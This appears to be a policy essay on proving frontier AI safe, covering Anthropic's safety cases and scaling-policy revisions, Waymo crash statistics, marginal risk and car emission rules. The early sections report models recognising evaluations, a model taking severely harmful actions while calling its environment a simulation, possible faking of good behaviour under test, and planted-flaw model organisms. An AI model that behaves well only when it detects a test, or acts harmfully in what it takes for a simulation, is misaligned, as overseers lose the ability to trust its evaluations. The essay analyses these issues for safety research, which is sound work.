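According to the pilot report, Opus 4 wrote something that clearly showed it had recognised a test (evaluation awareness) in about 5% of its conversations with an automated auditor. It had usually noticed an obvious clue, such as how odd it would be for anyone to give an AI system so much power over an important decision.

This figure is a minimum, because it counts only the cases in which the model stated its suspicion. Anthropic saw little change in the model's behaviour in those cases, which is mildly reassuring, but admitted that it was unclear what a model faking good behaviour would do differently then. The company also noted warning signs in the next models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which the pilot report did not cover.

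In the 2026 incidents, models did real damage while describing their surroundings as a test. The more common worry is the reverse, that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Making models better at telling tests from real use might prevent accidents like those of 2026, but it would also help a misaligned model to behave well only during tests.

The same difficulty makes it hard to show that newer models have improved. Anthropic built a simulated version of a misconfigured test to see what its models would do. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might have stopped if the systems had been real, but a simulation cannot establish that. Anthropic says that building tests representative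 of how a model behaves in use is an open research problem.

### What interpretability can add

In the pilot report, Anthropic said it had not significantly used interpretability to assess Opus 4. It expected interpretability to offer firmer assurance later, particularly against models that intentionally undermine their evaluations.

By September 2026, Anthropic was using interpretability to investigate the cybersecurity incidents and check whether Mythos 5's statements about being in a simulation matched its internal state. The analysis "weakly suggested" that some statements were inconsistent with that state or overstated the model's confidence. This was useful supporting evidence because it agreed with the results of the rerun experiments. But the researchers already knew which moments to examine, and behavioural evidence had given them reason to doubt the model's account.

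To show that a new model had no dangerous goals, a developer would have to search the model's internals without knowing what such a goal looked like, and be confident that it would have found any that existed. *Affirmative safety* proposed testing this ability by having a developer pick out the untrustworthy models from 100 that behaved identically.

The closest thing to this in the pilot report is two exercises with "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw. Anthropic's auditing methods caught the planted misbehaviour both times. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, someone with no other information would still expect a 1 in 4 chance of failure next time after two successes in two attempts. Anthropic acknowledges that strong model organisms are difficult to develop. A planted flaw may also be easier to find than one that arises by itself.

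### What safety engineers find missing

British regulators introduced safety cases in the nuclear industry in 1965, and engineers there and in other industries have since developed detailed expectations of them. Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for AI use the name but leave out much of the method. An engineer starts the case when development begins and keeps revising it after release, until the system goes out of service.

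They also find that some of these cases don't fully explain how their evidence supports their claims. One published outline puts evidence directly beneath the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence is enough. In the library chatbot example, this would be like presenting the tester's notes without explaining that the chatbot has no connection to the borrower database.

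Anthropic's August 2026 report meets some of these criticisms. It gives reasons for its main claims, examines how the company trained the models, and includes a section on its own limitations. But much of the case still depends on not having found evidence of dangerous goals. Anthropic can describe how it trained a model and what it tested for, but it cannot point to a feature of the design that makes such goals impossible.

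Feakins and colleagues are also wary of proposals to turn safety case arguments into hard standards, because a safety case should be flexible and specific to its setting. A fixed standard tells developers in advance what they must show, but they may focus on meeting it and overlook the danger. Flexibility, however, requires regulators who can judge a long technical argument, and the METR reviews show how much access and cooperation that takes.

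### Making sure somebody understands the argument

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a safety case may no longer show that anybody understands the system. In the past, people had to understand a system to write a good case for it. Now developers work under great time pressure, and AI can produce documents that look coherent even if nobody understands the system. Anthropic's August report already includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment, although the company also sought reviews from people.

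Barrett and colleagues propose that whoever decides to release or adopt a model should sign a statement that they understand enough to make that decision. They would have to understand the decision, how it was framed, the system in its setting, and the argument that the system is safe. Assessors would check whether they could explain each of these, reason about it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it, and revise their view. The statement would also list what the person did not understand and whether it mattered.

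The company would have to state the simplifications in its safety argument and explain why they are accurate enough for the decision. For example, it might assume that an AI model's abilities will stay roughly the same while a safety case is in force. That could be reasonable for one fixed version over a few weeks, but not if the supplier replaces the model during that time.

The researchers tried their method on an invented company, RobotCorp, which wants an AI agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. They started from Google DeepMind's argument about scheming and asked what else RobotCorp would need. They had to consider how quickly the company could respond after detecting sabotage, whether the agent might become more capable while the safety case still applied, and what would happen to flawed code in robots already sold. Applying the method led them to change both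 the system and the argument for its safety. They designed tests for the decision-makers but did not try them on anyone, so it is unclear how well the tests would work.

A law could probably require this sort of understanding now, and companies would find that requirement harder to satisfy with a six-thousand-page document that nobody has read. But understanding an argument does not make it strong. The requirement would help most if regulators were prepared to refuse a release when the person responsible could not explain why an important gap was acceptable.

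### Greenblatt's forecast

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, predicted in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025) that if AI advanced quickly, companies would probably not produce high-assurance safety cases, which are thorough arguments that the risk of catastrophe is very low. Feakins and colleagues report that Greenblatt also thought that writing safety cases could have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A team that has to defend a conclusion may pay too little attention to evidence against it.

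AI has advanced quickly, and so far the prediction looks right. Anthropic has done more than a pessimist might have expected, with repeated reports, stated limitations and outside reviews. But it has not given a defensible numerical estimate of the risk, and it became less confident as its models became more capable.

The events of 2026 also seem to support Greenblatt's preference for collecting evidence. Anthropic lowered its confidence because of incidents in its own test records, and it learned more about them by searching hundreds of millions of transcripts and rerunning the worst case. A regulator could require developers to keep such records, search them regularly and give outsiders access, without first settling whether anyone can show that a model has no hidden goals. These measures would not demonstrate that a model was safe before release, but they might have revealed the January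 incident before August.

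## Anthropic's promise to pause and its revision in 2026

In September 2023, Anthropic voluntarily took on an affirmative duty by promising in its Responsible Scaling Policy to hold back dangerous models until it had adequate protections for them. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 and gave up that promise in its original form. Some of the reasons it gave have little to do with feasibility, although supporters of the feasibility objection could cite the change as proof that even a willing developer cannot meet such a duty.

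### The original commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restates the 2023 promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless Anthropic has measures in place that keep the risks acceptable. Under this promise, if a model crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to help somebody make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have matching protections in place or wait until they were ready.

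Anthropic described two of these AI Safety Levels, ASL-2 and ASL-3, in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it found it hard to specify protections for models several generations away. An early commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* complained that ASL-4 had only a bulleted list of countermeasures, and wanted Anthropic to set out its best safety argument using current science and then explain why it would not be enough.

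Measuring how close a model was to a threshold also proved difficult. The 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer, so that tests would give a warning well before further scaling took a model past the threshold. According to Anthropic's policy page (2026), the company found after a year that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. It dropped the figure in October 2024. It also replaced tests chosen in advance with a requirement to make an affirmative case that each model was far enough from the thresholds. In March 2025 it gave up a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below.

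### Hubinger and Campos

Evan Hubinger, a research scientist at Anthropic who had helped draft the policy, defended the approach in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He welcomed the campaign for a pause in AI development but thought it lacked a coherent policy. A scaling policy specifies when a developer must stop and what it must do before continuing. Hubinger saw good scaling policies as a practical way to bring about a pause and wanted the public to support them.

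Such a pause is required only if a model reaches the threshold before the developer finishes its protections. Hubinger's side could regard a developer's never having to pause as success, but campaigners for a general halt could not.

Campos replied that year in *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong*. He compared the policies with ISO/IEC 31000, a general standard for managing risk, and accused their supporters of "overselling and underdelivering". He thought existing frameworks for managing AI risk would have been a better starting point, though he expected much of the work on scaling policies to be useful.

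A framework from the organisation SaferAI shows what the risk-management approach could involve. Developers would do most of the work before the final training run, search for dangers that nobody had listed, and make one named person accountable for each risk. They would also track measures besides test scores, such as the share of interactions in which users break through a model's protections.

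Later events gave each side some support. Hubinger's argument held up for ASL-3, which had a written standard. Anthropic built filters to meet it and applied them to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution. But that month it also excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the standard, arguing that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the filters. The critics were right about ASL-4, because nobody can tell when a pause should end if the standard for ending it hasn't been written.

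A third essay from the period, *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, predicted that company policies would help governments regulate effectively. Anthropic later said its policy had helped inform laws in California, New York and the European Union that require developers to publish safety frameworks.

### The old and new texts

By early 2026 Anthropic was struggling with another threshold, for models that could automate AI research. On 10 February the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later it published a complete rewrite of the policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

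| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic promise | No training or deployment of a catastrophically dangerous model without adequate protections | Company plans, kept separate from recommendations that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone |
| Protections for more capable models | A required set for each threshold, with the highest sets largely undefined | A recommendation that every frontier developer make a strong argument for safety |
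| Other developers | Anthropic would keep its own models' risks acceptable whatever others did | Anthropic must delay only in certain situations that depend on its competitors |
| Future safety work | Protections were a condition of going ahead | Public goals, which Anthropic grades itself on and may change |
| Reporting | Reports on models' capabilities and safeguards, with public overviews | A risk report every three to six months on all publicly deployed models and some internal ones |
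| Outside scrutiny | Expert input on assessments | Public outside review, compulsory in some cases |

Anthropic said it would keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons. For more dangerous abilities, it moved the strictest demands into its recommendations. At the threshold for automated research, for example, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even its own chief executive could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic recommends this to the whole industry, including itself, but does not promise to do it.

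The new policy requires a delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up research. In one, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the other, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and must match them. Neither rule covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is the situation that worried Anthropic most. Both rules also require evidence about other companies, which Anthropic expects it will often lack.

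The reporting duties are stricter than before. Anthropic must say whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models pose as much risk. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on the comparison with competitors, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board.

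Anthropic must obtain outside review when a report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and the public version omits information readers would need to judge the risk. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They cannot stop a release, because Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the extra transparency but notes that it still relies largely on the company's own reporting.

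### Anthropic's reasons

In explaining the revision, Anthropic (2026) says that thresholds set in advance were far more ambiguous than it had expected. In biology, neither quick tests nor a long laboratory trial had shown whether the risk was low or high. This scientific reason for the revision supports the feasibility objection.

Uncertain tests do not explain why Anthropic gave up the promise to pause. When the company could not tell whether a model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, it applied the protections anyway, and says it did so at reasonable cost. Uncertain tests make such a promise more expensive to keep because the developer has to act on some false alarms, but they force a pause only if the developer cannot provide the protections.

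Anthropic feared that this would happen at higher levels. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND that found that SL5, a security standard meant to stop the most capable attackers from stealing a model, is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. This is a serious practical obstacle, but Anthropic now generally recommends something close to SL4, even for models that automate AI research, so its new recommendations may still be possible to follow. Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat the policy's purpose.

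The competitive reason is that one developer's pause might make the world less safe. Suppose four developers each add a 1% risk of catastrophe a year, for a total of about 4%. If one pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to about 3%. But if its customers and researchers move to the least careful competitor, and that competitor's risk rises to 2.5%, the total is about 4.5%. The argument depends on how much the others' risk would rise, and the policy contains no estimate of this. Anthropic says the situation had not yet arisen when it made the change but looked likely enough to prepare for.

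Anthropic also blamed politics, saying that governments had moved slowly and that American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. In its 2023 policy, the company had assumed that by the time models reached the higher levels, governments would see the danger and help put the protections in place. In June, Anthropic called for a plan to pause AI development if society could not manage it, but repeated the competitive argument, warning that one company slowing down alone could backfire (The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026)).

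GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow. But GovAI worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

### From version 3.1 to the delay of November

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company could pause even when the policy did not require it. Later that month, version 3.2 gave the trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May, version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, says that in cases the rules on competitors do not cover, the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. It also guarantees at least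 200 employees access to the complete risk reports, which all staff with regular clearance had previously been entitled to see. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

These thresholds are hard to define, and Anthropic admits that the one for automated research "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February, the company defined it as a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers could not tell whether this meant doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic specified the rate of progress. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective computing power, a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). In July, Anthropic added that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI sped up research but other factors slowed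 progress by as much.

In November the company decided it had met the threshold anyway. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces the decision through documents Anthropic filed before its public share sale. Anthropic told investors on 2 November that it might meet the threshold imminently, and on 10 November that it had done so, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not think any model it had released by then met the threshold. METR had already found it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by July. Zinner reports that METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations, however, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

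Under version 3.4, meeting this threshold triggers planned measures but does not by itself require a pause. The measures include ambitious security research, detailed records of AI development and outside review of risk reports. Anthropic has completed at least one. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), in October the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, nearly three months early. It had compared the system with the combined efforts of outsiders it rewards for finding such weaknesses.

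On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

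In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's actions as voluntary. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### Infeasible, costly or unenforced

The case is weaker evidence of infeasibility than it first appears, because Anthropic changed the policy before it had to find out whether it could write and meet an ASL-4 standard. Its decision in November also shows that a developer can declare, on incomplete evidence, that a model has reached a threshold, as Anthropic had in effect done for biology in 2025. Ambiguous tests are a good reason to decide early, but they cannot explain why crossing a threshold no longer leads to a pause.

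Competitive pressure explains that better. Amodei has proposed that every developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait by itself. The company is apparently willing to wait four to six times as long if its competitors have to wait too.

A company's explanation of why it cannot accept a duty still deserves some suspicion, since it would have a commercial reason to keep releasing models whether or not the explanation was true. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when it announced the six-week delay, so investors evidently did not regard a short pause as ruinous, though this is little evidence of how they would view a year-long one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't.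 He also thinks that Anthropic's strategy of setting an example while leading the field speeds up the race, and that the standards it sets are "woefully inadequate".

Whichever reason weighed most, it matters that nobody outside Anthropic enforced the promise. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, but nobody outside has to agree to it. Under a law with the same wording as the 2023 promise, Anthropic would have had to meet the standard, stop, or persuade legislators to change the law.

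Amodei now wants something close to such a law. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that he has called for rules that block the training or deployment of models above certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Such rules would hold every company to nearly the same promise Anthropic made in 2023. They would remove much of American companies' competitive reason not to pause, though not the worry about developers abroad.

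Legislators could copy what Anthropic did with ASL-3 and treat a threshold as crossed whenever a developer cannot rule that out, although a law would not make the tests any clearer. Developers could then release models for which adequate protections exist, but all of them would have to hold back other models until somebody had built the protections.

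## Self-driving cars and safety by comparison

Some people would let a developer meet an affirmative safety duty by showing only that a system is safer than what it replaces, or that it adds little to existing dangers. Self-driving cars are the most thorough test of this idea, because police and insurers have counted human drivers' crashes for decades and one company's cars have now driven enough miles for a comparison.

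### The RAND calculation

In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013, and 32,719 people died in crashes, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the 3/n bound, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

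That calculation assumes that the cars never kill anyone. If a fleet's true death rate were instead 20% below the human rate, its developer would need about 5 billion miles to have a 50% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the fleet is safer than human drivers. An 80% chance would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same 100 cars. If the true rate were only 5% below the human one, an 80% chance would take 215 billion miles.

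The numbers grow so fast because luck affects how many people die. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would have about 54 deaths and the safer fleet about 43. A count of 43 typically varies by about its square root, between six and seven, so a gap of 11 is only just large enough to stand out. If H is the human death rate and A is the improvement as a fraction, then

miles needed = (1 − A) × z² / (A² × H)

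Here z depends on the level of confidence and the chance of success the developer wants. It is 1.645 for the 5 billion figure and 2.487 for the 11 billion figure. Because A is squared, halving the improvement roughly quadruples the distance. Rarer harms also take more miles to measure. Reported injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so a developer could detect a 20% improvement in injuries in 161 million miles.

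Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test-driving alone. They recommended pilot studies, along with regulations designed to change as evidence came in.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, expanded in stages. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars covered 74,000 miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024. Mileage grew similarly in San Francisco from 2022 and in Los Angeles from 2023.

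Waymo publishes a comparison covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. It compares its cars' crash rate with the rate of police-reported crashes among human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Because people do not report about a third of injury crashes to the police, Waymo also raises the human rate for injury crashes, but not for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

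| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 180 | about 1,020 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | about 80 | about 440 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published rates and reductions, and the intervals don't include uncertainty in the human rate. The last interval is the widest because it is based on only three crashes.

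Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, used a different method. They read reports of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one, counting doubtful cases against Waymo. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than human drivers' (confidence interval 60% to 75%). The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The rate of all reportable crashes was only 35% lower in San Francisco and no lower in Austin, where Waymo had driven little.

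### Objections to the baseline

The average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* discusses a stricter one, an imaginary driver who is never impaired and always watches the road. Waymo uses this standard when it studies how well its cars avoid collisions, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for such a driver because nobody records how many miles people drive while unimpaired and attentive. Professional drivers are not clearly a stricter standard. City Journal cites New York research in which Uber and Lyft drivers crashed slightly more often than other drivers, and yellow cab drivers more often still.

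Robotaxis also travel empty much of the time, so they carry fewer people who could be hurt. Nearly half the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside. This explains part of the fall in injuries, but crashes that set off an airbag fell by just as much, and airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

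*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports an objection from the engineer Phil Koopman. Waymo often changes its software, and miles driven by an old version may be weak evidence about a new one. Koopman wants companies to "reset the odometer" after major updates. Waymo could still collect enough data on injuries under that rule. Over 10 million miles, which its cars cover within weeks, human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes and Waymo's cars about seven at their present rate. But no version would stay in use long enough for a similar comparison of deaths.

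An average crash rate also misses failures that affect every car at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped and blocked major junctions. Human drivers mostly make mistakes one at a time, but the same flaw can affect every car in a fleet or every copy of an AI model.

The results apply to one company. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that Waymo's competitors do not publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. One competitor, Cruise, closed after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian about 20 feet in 2023. A law that relied on such comparisons would have to make AI companies disclose how much people use their systems, as IIHS wants for cars.

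The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, a reply to Zipper, contends that reductions of 80% to 90% on many measures are enough to show this. That seems right for injuries on the streets where Waymo drives, since none of these objections comes close to explaining a gap of that size.

### Deaths remain hard to measure

Human drivers would have been in about one fatal crash over the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied, at the human rate they calculated. Waymo's cars were in none, but drivers no safer than average would have had a one in three chance of also being in none.

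Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes after about 127 million miles, though Zipper says the company was not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher, divided the miles by the deaths and got a worse rate than American drivers, who average about one death per 80 million miles. But two events are compatible with anything from one death per 18 million miles to one per 520 million. The method also counts a death fully against Waymo even if other cars were also in the crash.

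Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone. If its true death rate were 80% below Kalra and Paddock's figure for human drivers, it would need to drive about 580 million miles to have a good chance of showing that the rate was lower at all. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison would take 2 billion miles.

Even for injuries, the evidence came after release. Waymo says it decides whether a car is safe enough beforehand, using a safety case rather than the comparison, and later uses the crash data to test whether that decision was sound. A contributor to a mailing list for safety engineers argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that road miles should add to the confidence a developer had before the car went into operation. The contributor says strong claims remain hard to prove because the result depends heavily on that earlier confidence.

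A regulator can allow self-driving cars on the road before their safety has been demonstrated because a crash usually harms only a few people and the company can withdraw the cars. An AI developer could likewise release a model to a small group, count the harms and then expand. This would work for harms such as bad medical advice or faulty code, but it would work badly for harms so large that even one case is unacceptable. It would not work at all for models with downloadable weights, because nobody can recall the weights once they are released.

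### Marginal risk

For AI models, the comparison is usually of marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do without it. In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a method for assessing it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a paper on models with downloadable weights. An analyst first describes a specific threat, then establishes how large it already is and how well existing defences cope. Next, the analyst looks for evidence that the model makes the threat worse, asks how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

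Applied to phishing, the method would test whether criminals with the model deceive more people than they did before, despite email filters, rather than whether the model can write a deceptive email. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues found that existing research was mostly insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models. The same lack of research affects a developer who has to show that the added risk is small.

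The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues measured marginal risk directly, with the internet alone as its baseline. If the comparison group had used a slightly older AI model instead, the difference would probably have been smaller, even though the newer model would have been just as capable.

A robotaxi replaces a human driver, so a lower crash rate means fewer crashes. But a model that helps attackers usually doesn't replace anyone, so its developer can show at most that it adds little risk.

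The claim that a model adds little risk can be true of every model and still mislead. Suppose attackers would succeed 100 times in a decade without AI, and 110 times if they could use either of two equally capable models. Withdrawing one model would not prevent any attacks, because the attackers would use the other. Each developer could truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, even though the two models together account for ten additional successful attacks.

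### When a competitor releases first

Several companies have written this reasoning into their safety policies. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might reduce its required safeguards if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable protections. It would first have to confirm that this had happened, judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the reduction publicly. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

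Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy generally promised to keep risks acceptable, but a footnote made a similar exception. If a competitor passed a capability threshold without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own, because its share of the added risk would be small. If it did, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework said more loosely that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

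These clauses make much more sense for misuse than for loss of control. If anyone can download an unprotected model that is just as good at designing an attack, a filter on OpenAI's model protects few people. But a second badly controlled model adds risk even if a competitor already has one, because each could cause its own disaster.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer would also require very few safeguards if that developer had almost none. The condition on overall risk is much stronger, but OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met it.

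### The European reference model

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with EU law, lets a developer do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer may, for example, skip an independent outside evaluation. It must generally have put the reference model through the full assessment and found its risks acceptable. It must also know the reference model well, which rules out most competitors' models.

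To qualify, the new model must not create materially different ways of causing harm. It must score no higher than the reference model on relevant quick tests, apart from a negligible margin of error, and have no known differences in design or protections that would foreseeably raise the risk. A smaller, cheaper version of an assessed model could meet these conditions. A new frontier model usually could not, because its developer built it to score higher.

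The provision therefore avoids much of the feasibility objection for minor releases, but the objection still applies to the models that prompted it. The provision also assumes that the tests reveal as much about one model as about the other, which may be false if one of them recognises tests more often.

### How small steps add up

Comparison with the previous model can also let risk rise a little at a time. Suppose a rule allows any release that is at most 10% riskier than the one before, and a developer uses the full allowance each time. After ten releases the risk is

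1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

times the original. A risk of 1 in 1,000 a year would have become about 1 in 390, although every release had passed. After 25 releases the risk would be nearly 11 times the original.

A stricter rule that allowed no increase would have much the same effect if the tests were too coarse to detect a 10% rise. The tests for biological weapons are that coarse, since the laboratory trial could not rule out even a doubling. Even a test that reliably detected a doubling would still pass all ten releases.

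The obvious remedy is to compare every release with the same original model. The risk would then exceed twice the baseline at the eighth release, when the coarse tests that developers already have could detect it. The European code has a partial version of this remedy. A model that took the shortcut should not become the next reference, because it has not gone through the full assessment.

A fixed baseline can go out of date, however. Kalra and Paddock note that Americans had 1.73 road deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 and 1.09 in 2013, so a car that only matched the drivers of 1994 would have been less safe than human drivers two decades later. Regulators would have to revise the baseline occasionally, but if they raised it whenever a riskier model came out, risk would gradually increase as before.

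### Harms with no human baseline

When an AI system takes over a job that people already do, regulators can often copy the approach used for cars. For example, they could compare an AI programmer with human programmers by counting the security flaws each leaves in the same amount of code. But there is no human record to compare with a model that evades its developer's control across thousands of copies, and there are no past attempts to count for a novel weapon.

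A developer could use an earlier model as the baseline for such harms, but nobody has shown that the earlier models were safe. They may not have caused a disaster yet, but a year or two of use without one is weak evidence of safety. A later discovery can also undermine the baseline, as discovery of the January 2026 incident would have done if a regulator had accepted Claude Opus 4.6 as the baseline that February.

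Some critics would therefore add a cap on total risk that covers all the models in use and counts growth in how much people use them. Koopman similarly says that countries should look at road deaths per head of population, not per mile, because cheap and pleasant robotaxis may lead people to travel more. Waymo's injury rate is low enough that injuries would rise only if each human-driven mile it replaced became more than five robotaxi miles. The margin may be smaller for AI models. If a new model halved the risk per use but people used it four times as much, the total risk would double.

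A cap on risk needs an absolute figure. Regulators could set one for harms that are common enough to count, such as road injuries, but for biological weapons the figure would rest on guesses about how many people are trying to build them. For rare catastrophes, a fixed baseline would limit how far the risk could rise above a level that nobody has measured.

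## Car emission limits, crash dummies and rules that force new technology

Another reply to the feasibility objection is that developers cannot yet show that their models are safe, but a legal duty to do so would change that. If a company could not sell its next model without good evidence of safety, it would have to pay for the research that produces such evidence. *Shifting the burden of proof* relied on similar reasoning when it proposed caution until companies had developed the tests.

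Legislators have imposed technology-forcing rules of this kind on other industries. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) compares two that applied to American carmakers, and argues that how regulators carry out such rules strongly affects how new technology develops and spreads. *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (Johnson, 2016) describes the US Clean Air Act of 1970 as probably the most famous American example. The Act set limits on car exhaust that the industry said it could not meet, but eventually did meet for the most part, several years late.

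### Limits that no car could meet

*International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, on the carmakers' challenge to the limits, covers much of this history. The court quotes a 1970 estimate that cars caused more than 60% of the country's air pollution. Federal laws of the 1960s had required only what was already feasible, and progress was slow. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay emission controls, and the carmakers settled. The same year, Johnson reports, Chrysler's head of emission control gave a paper called "We've done the job—What's Next?", which put the national cost of developing further controls at $10 billion.

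Congress then required 1975 models to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel (hydrocarbons) than the limits for 1970 models allowed. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set the limits at 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide and 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons per mile, which a car had to meet for 50,000 miles. A limit of 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile was to follow for 1976 models.

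Engineers already had a good idea of how to cut car emissions. A catalytic converter sits in the exhaust system and uses metals such as platinum to turn pollutants into harmless gases. *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979) found that in 1957 the industry's own researchers had called converters the most promising way to reduce hydrocarbons. The researchers also warned that converters were noisy, hot and bulky, and that the lead in petrol ruined the catalyst.

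The carmakers had a poor record of predicting what they could do. In March 1964 they told California they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In June the state approved four devices, three of them converters from outside suppliers. By August the carmakers had found that they could fit their own controls to the 1966 models.

### Two ways to be wrong

The Clean Air Act included what one senator called a "realistic escape hatch". The EPA could suspend the 1975 limits for one year if a carmaker had tried in good faith to meet them and could show that the necessary technology was not available. The delay also had to be essential to the public interest, and the EPA could not grant it if a National Academy of Sciences study had shown that the technology existed. Five manufacturers applied in 1972, and the EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, refused them all.

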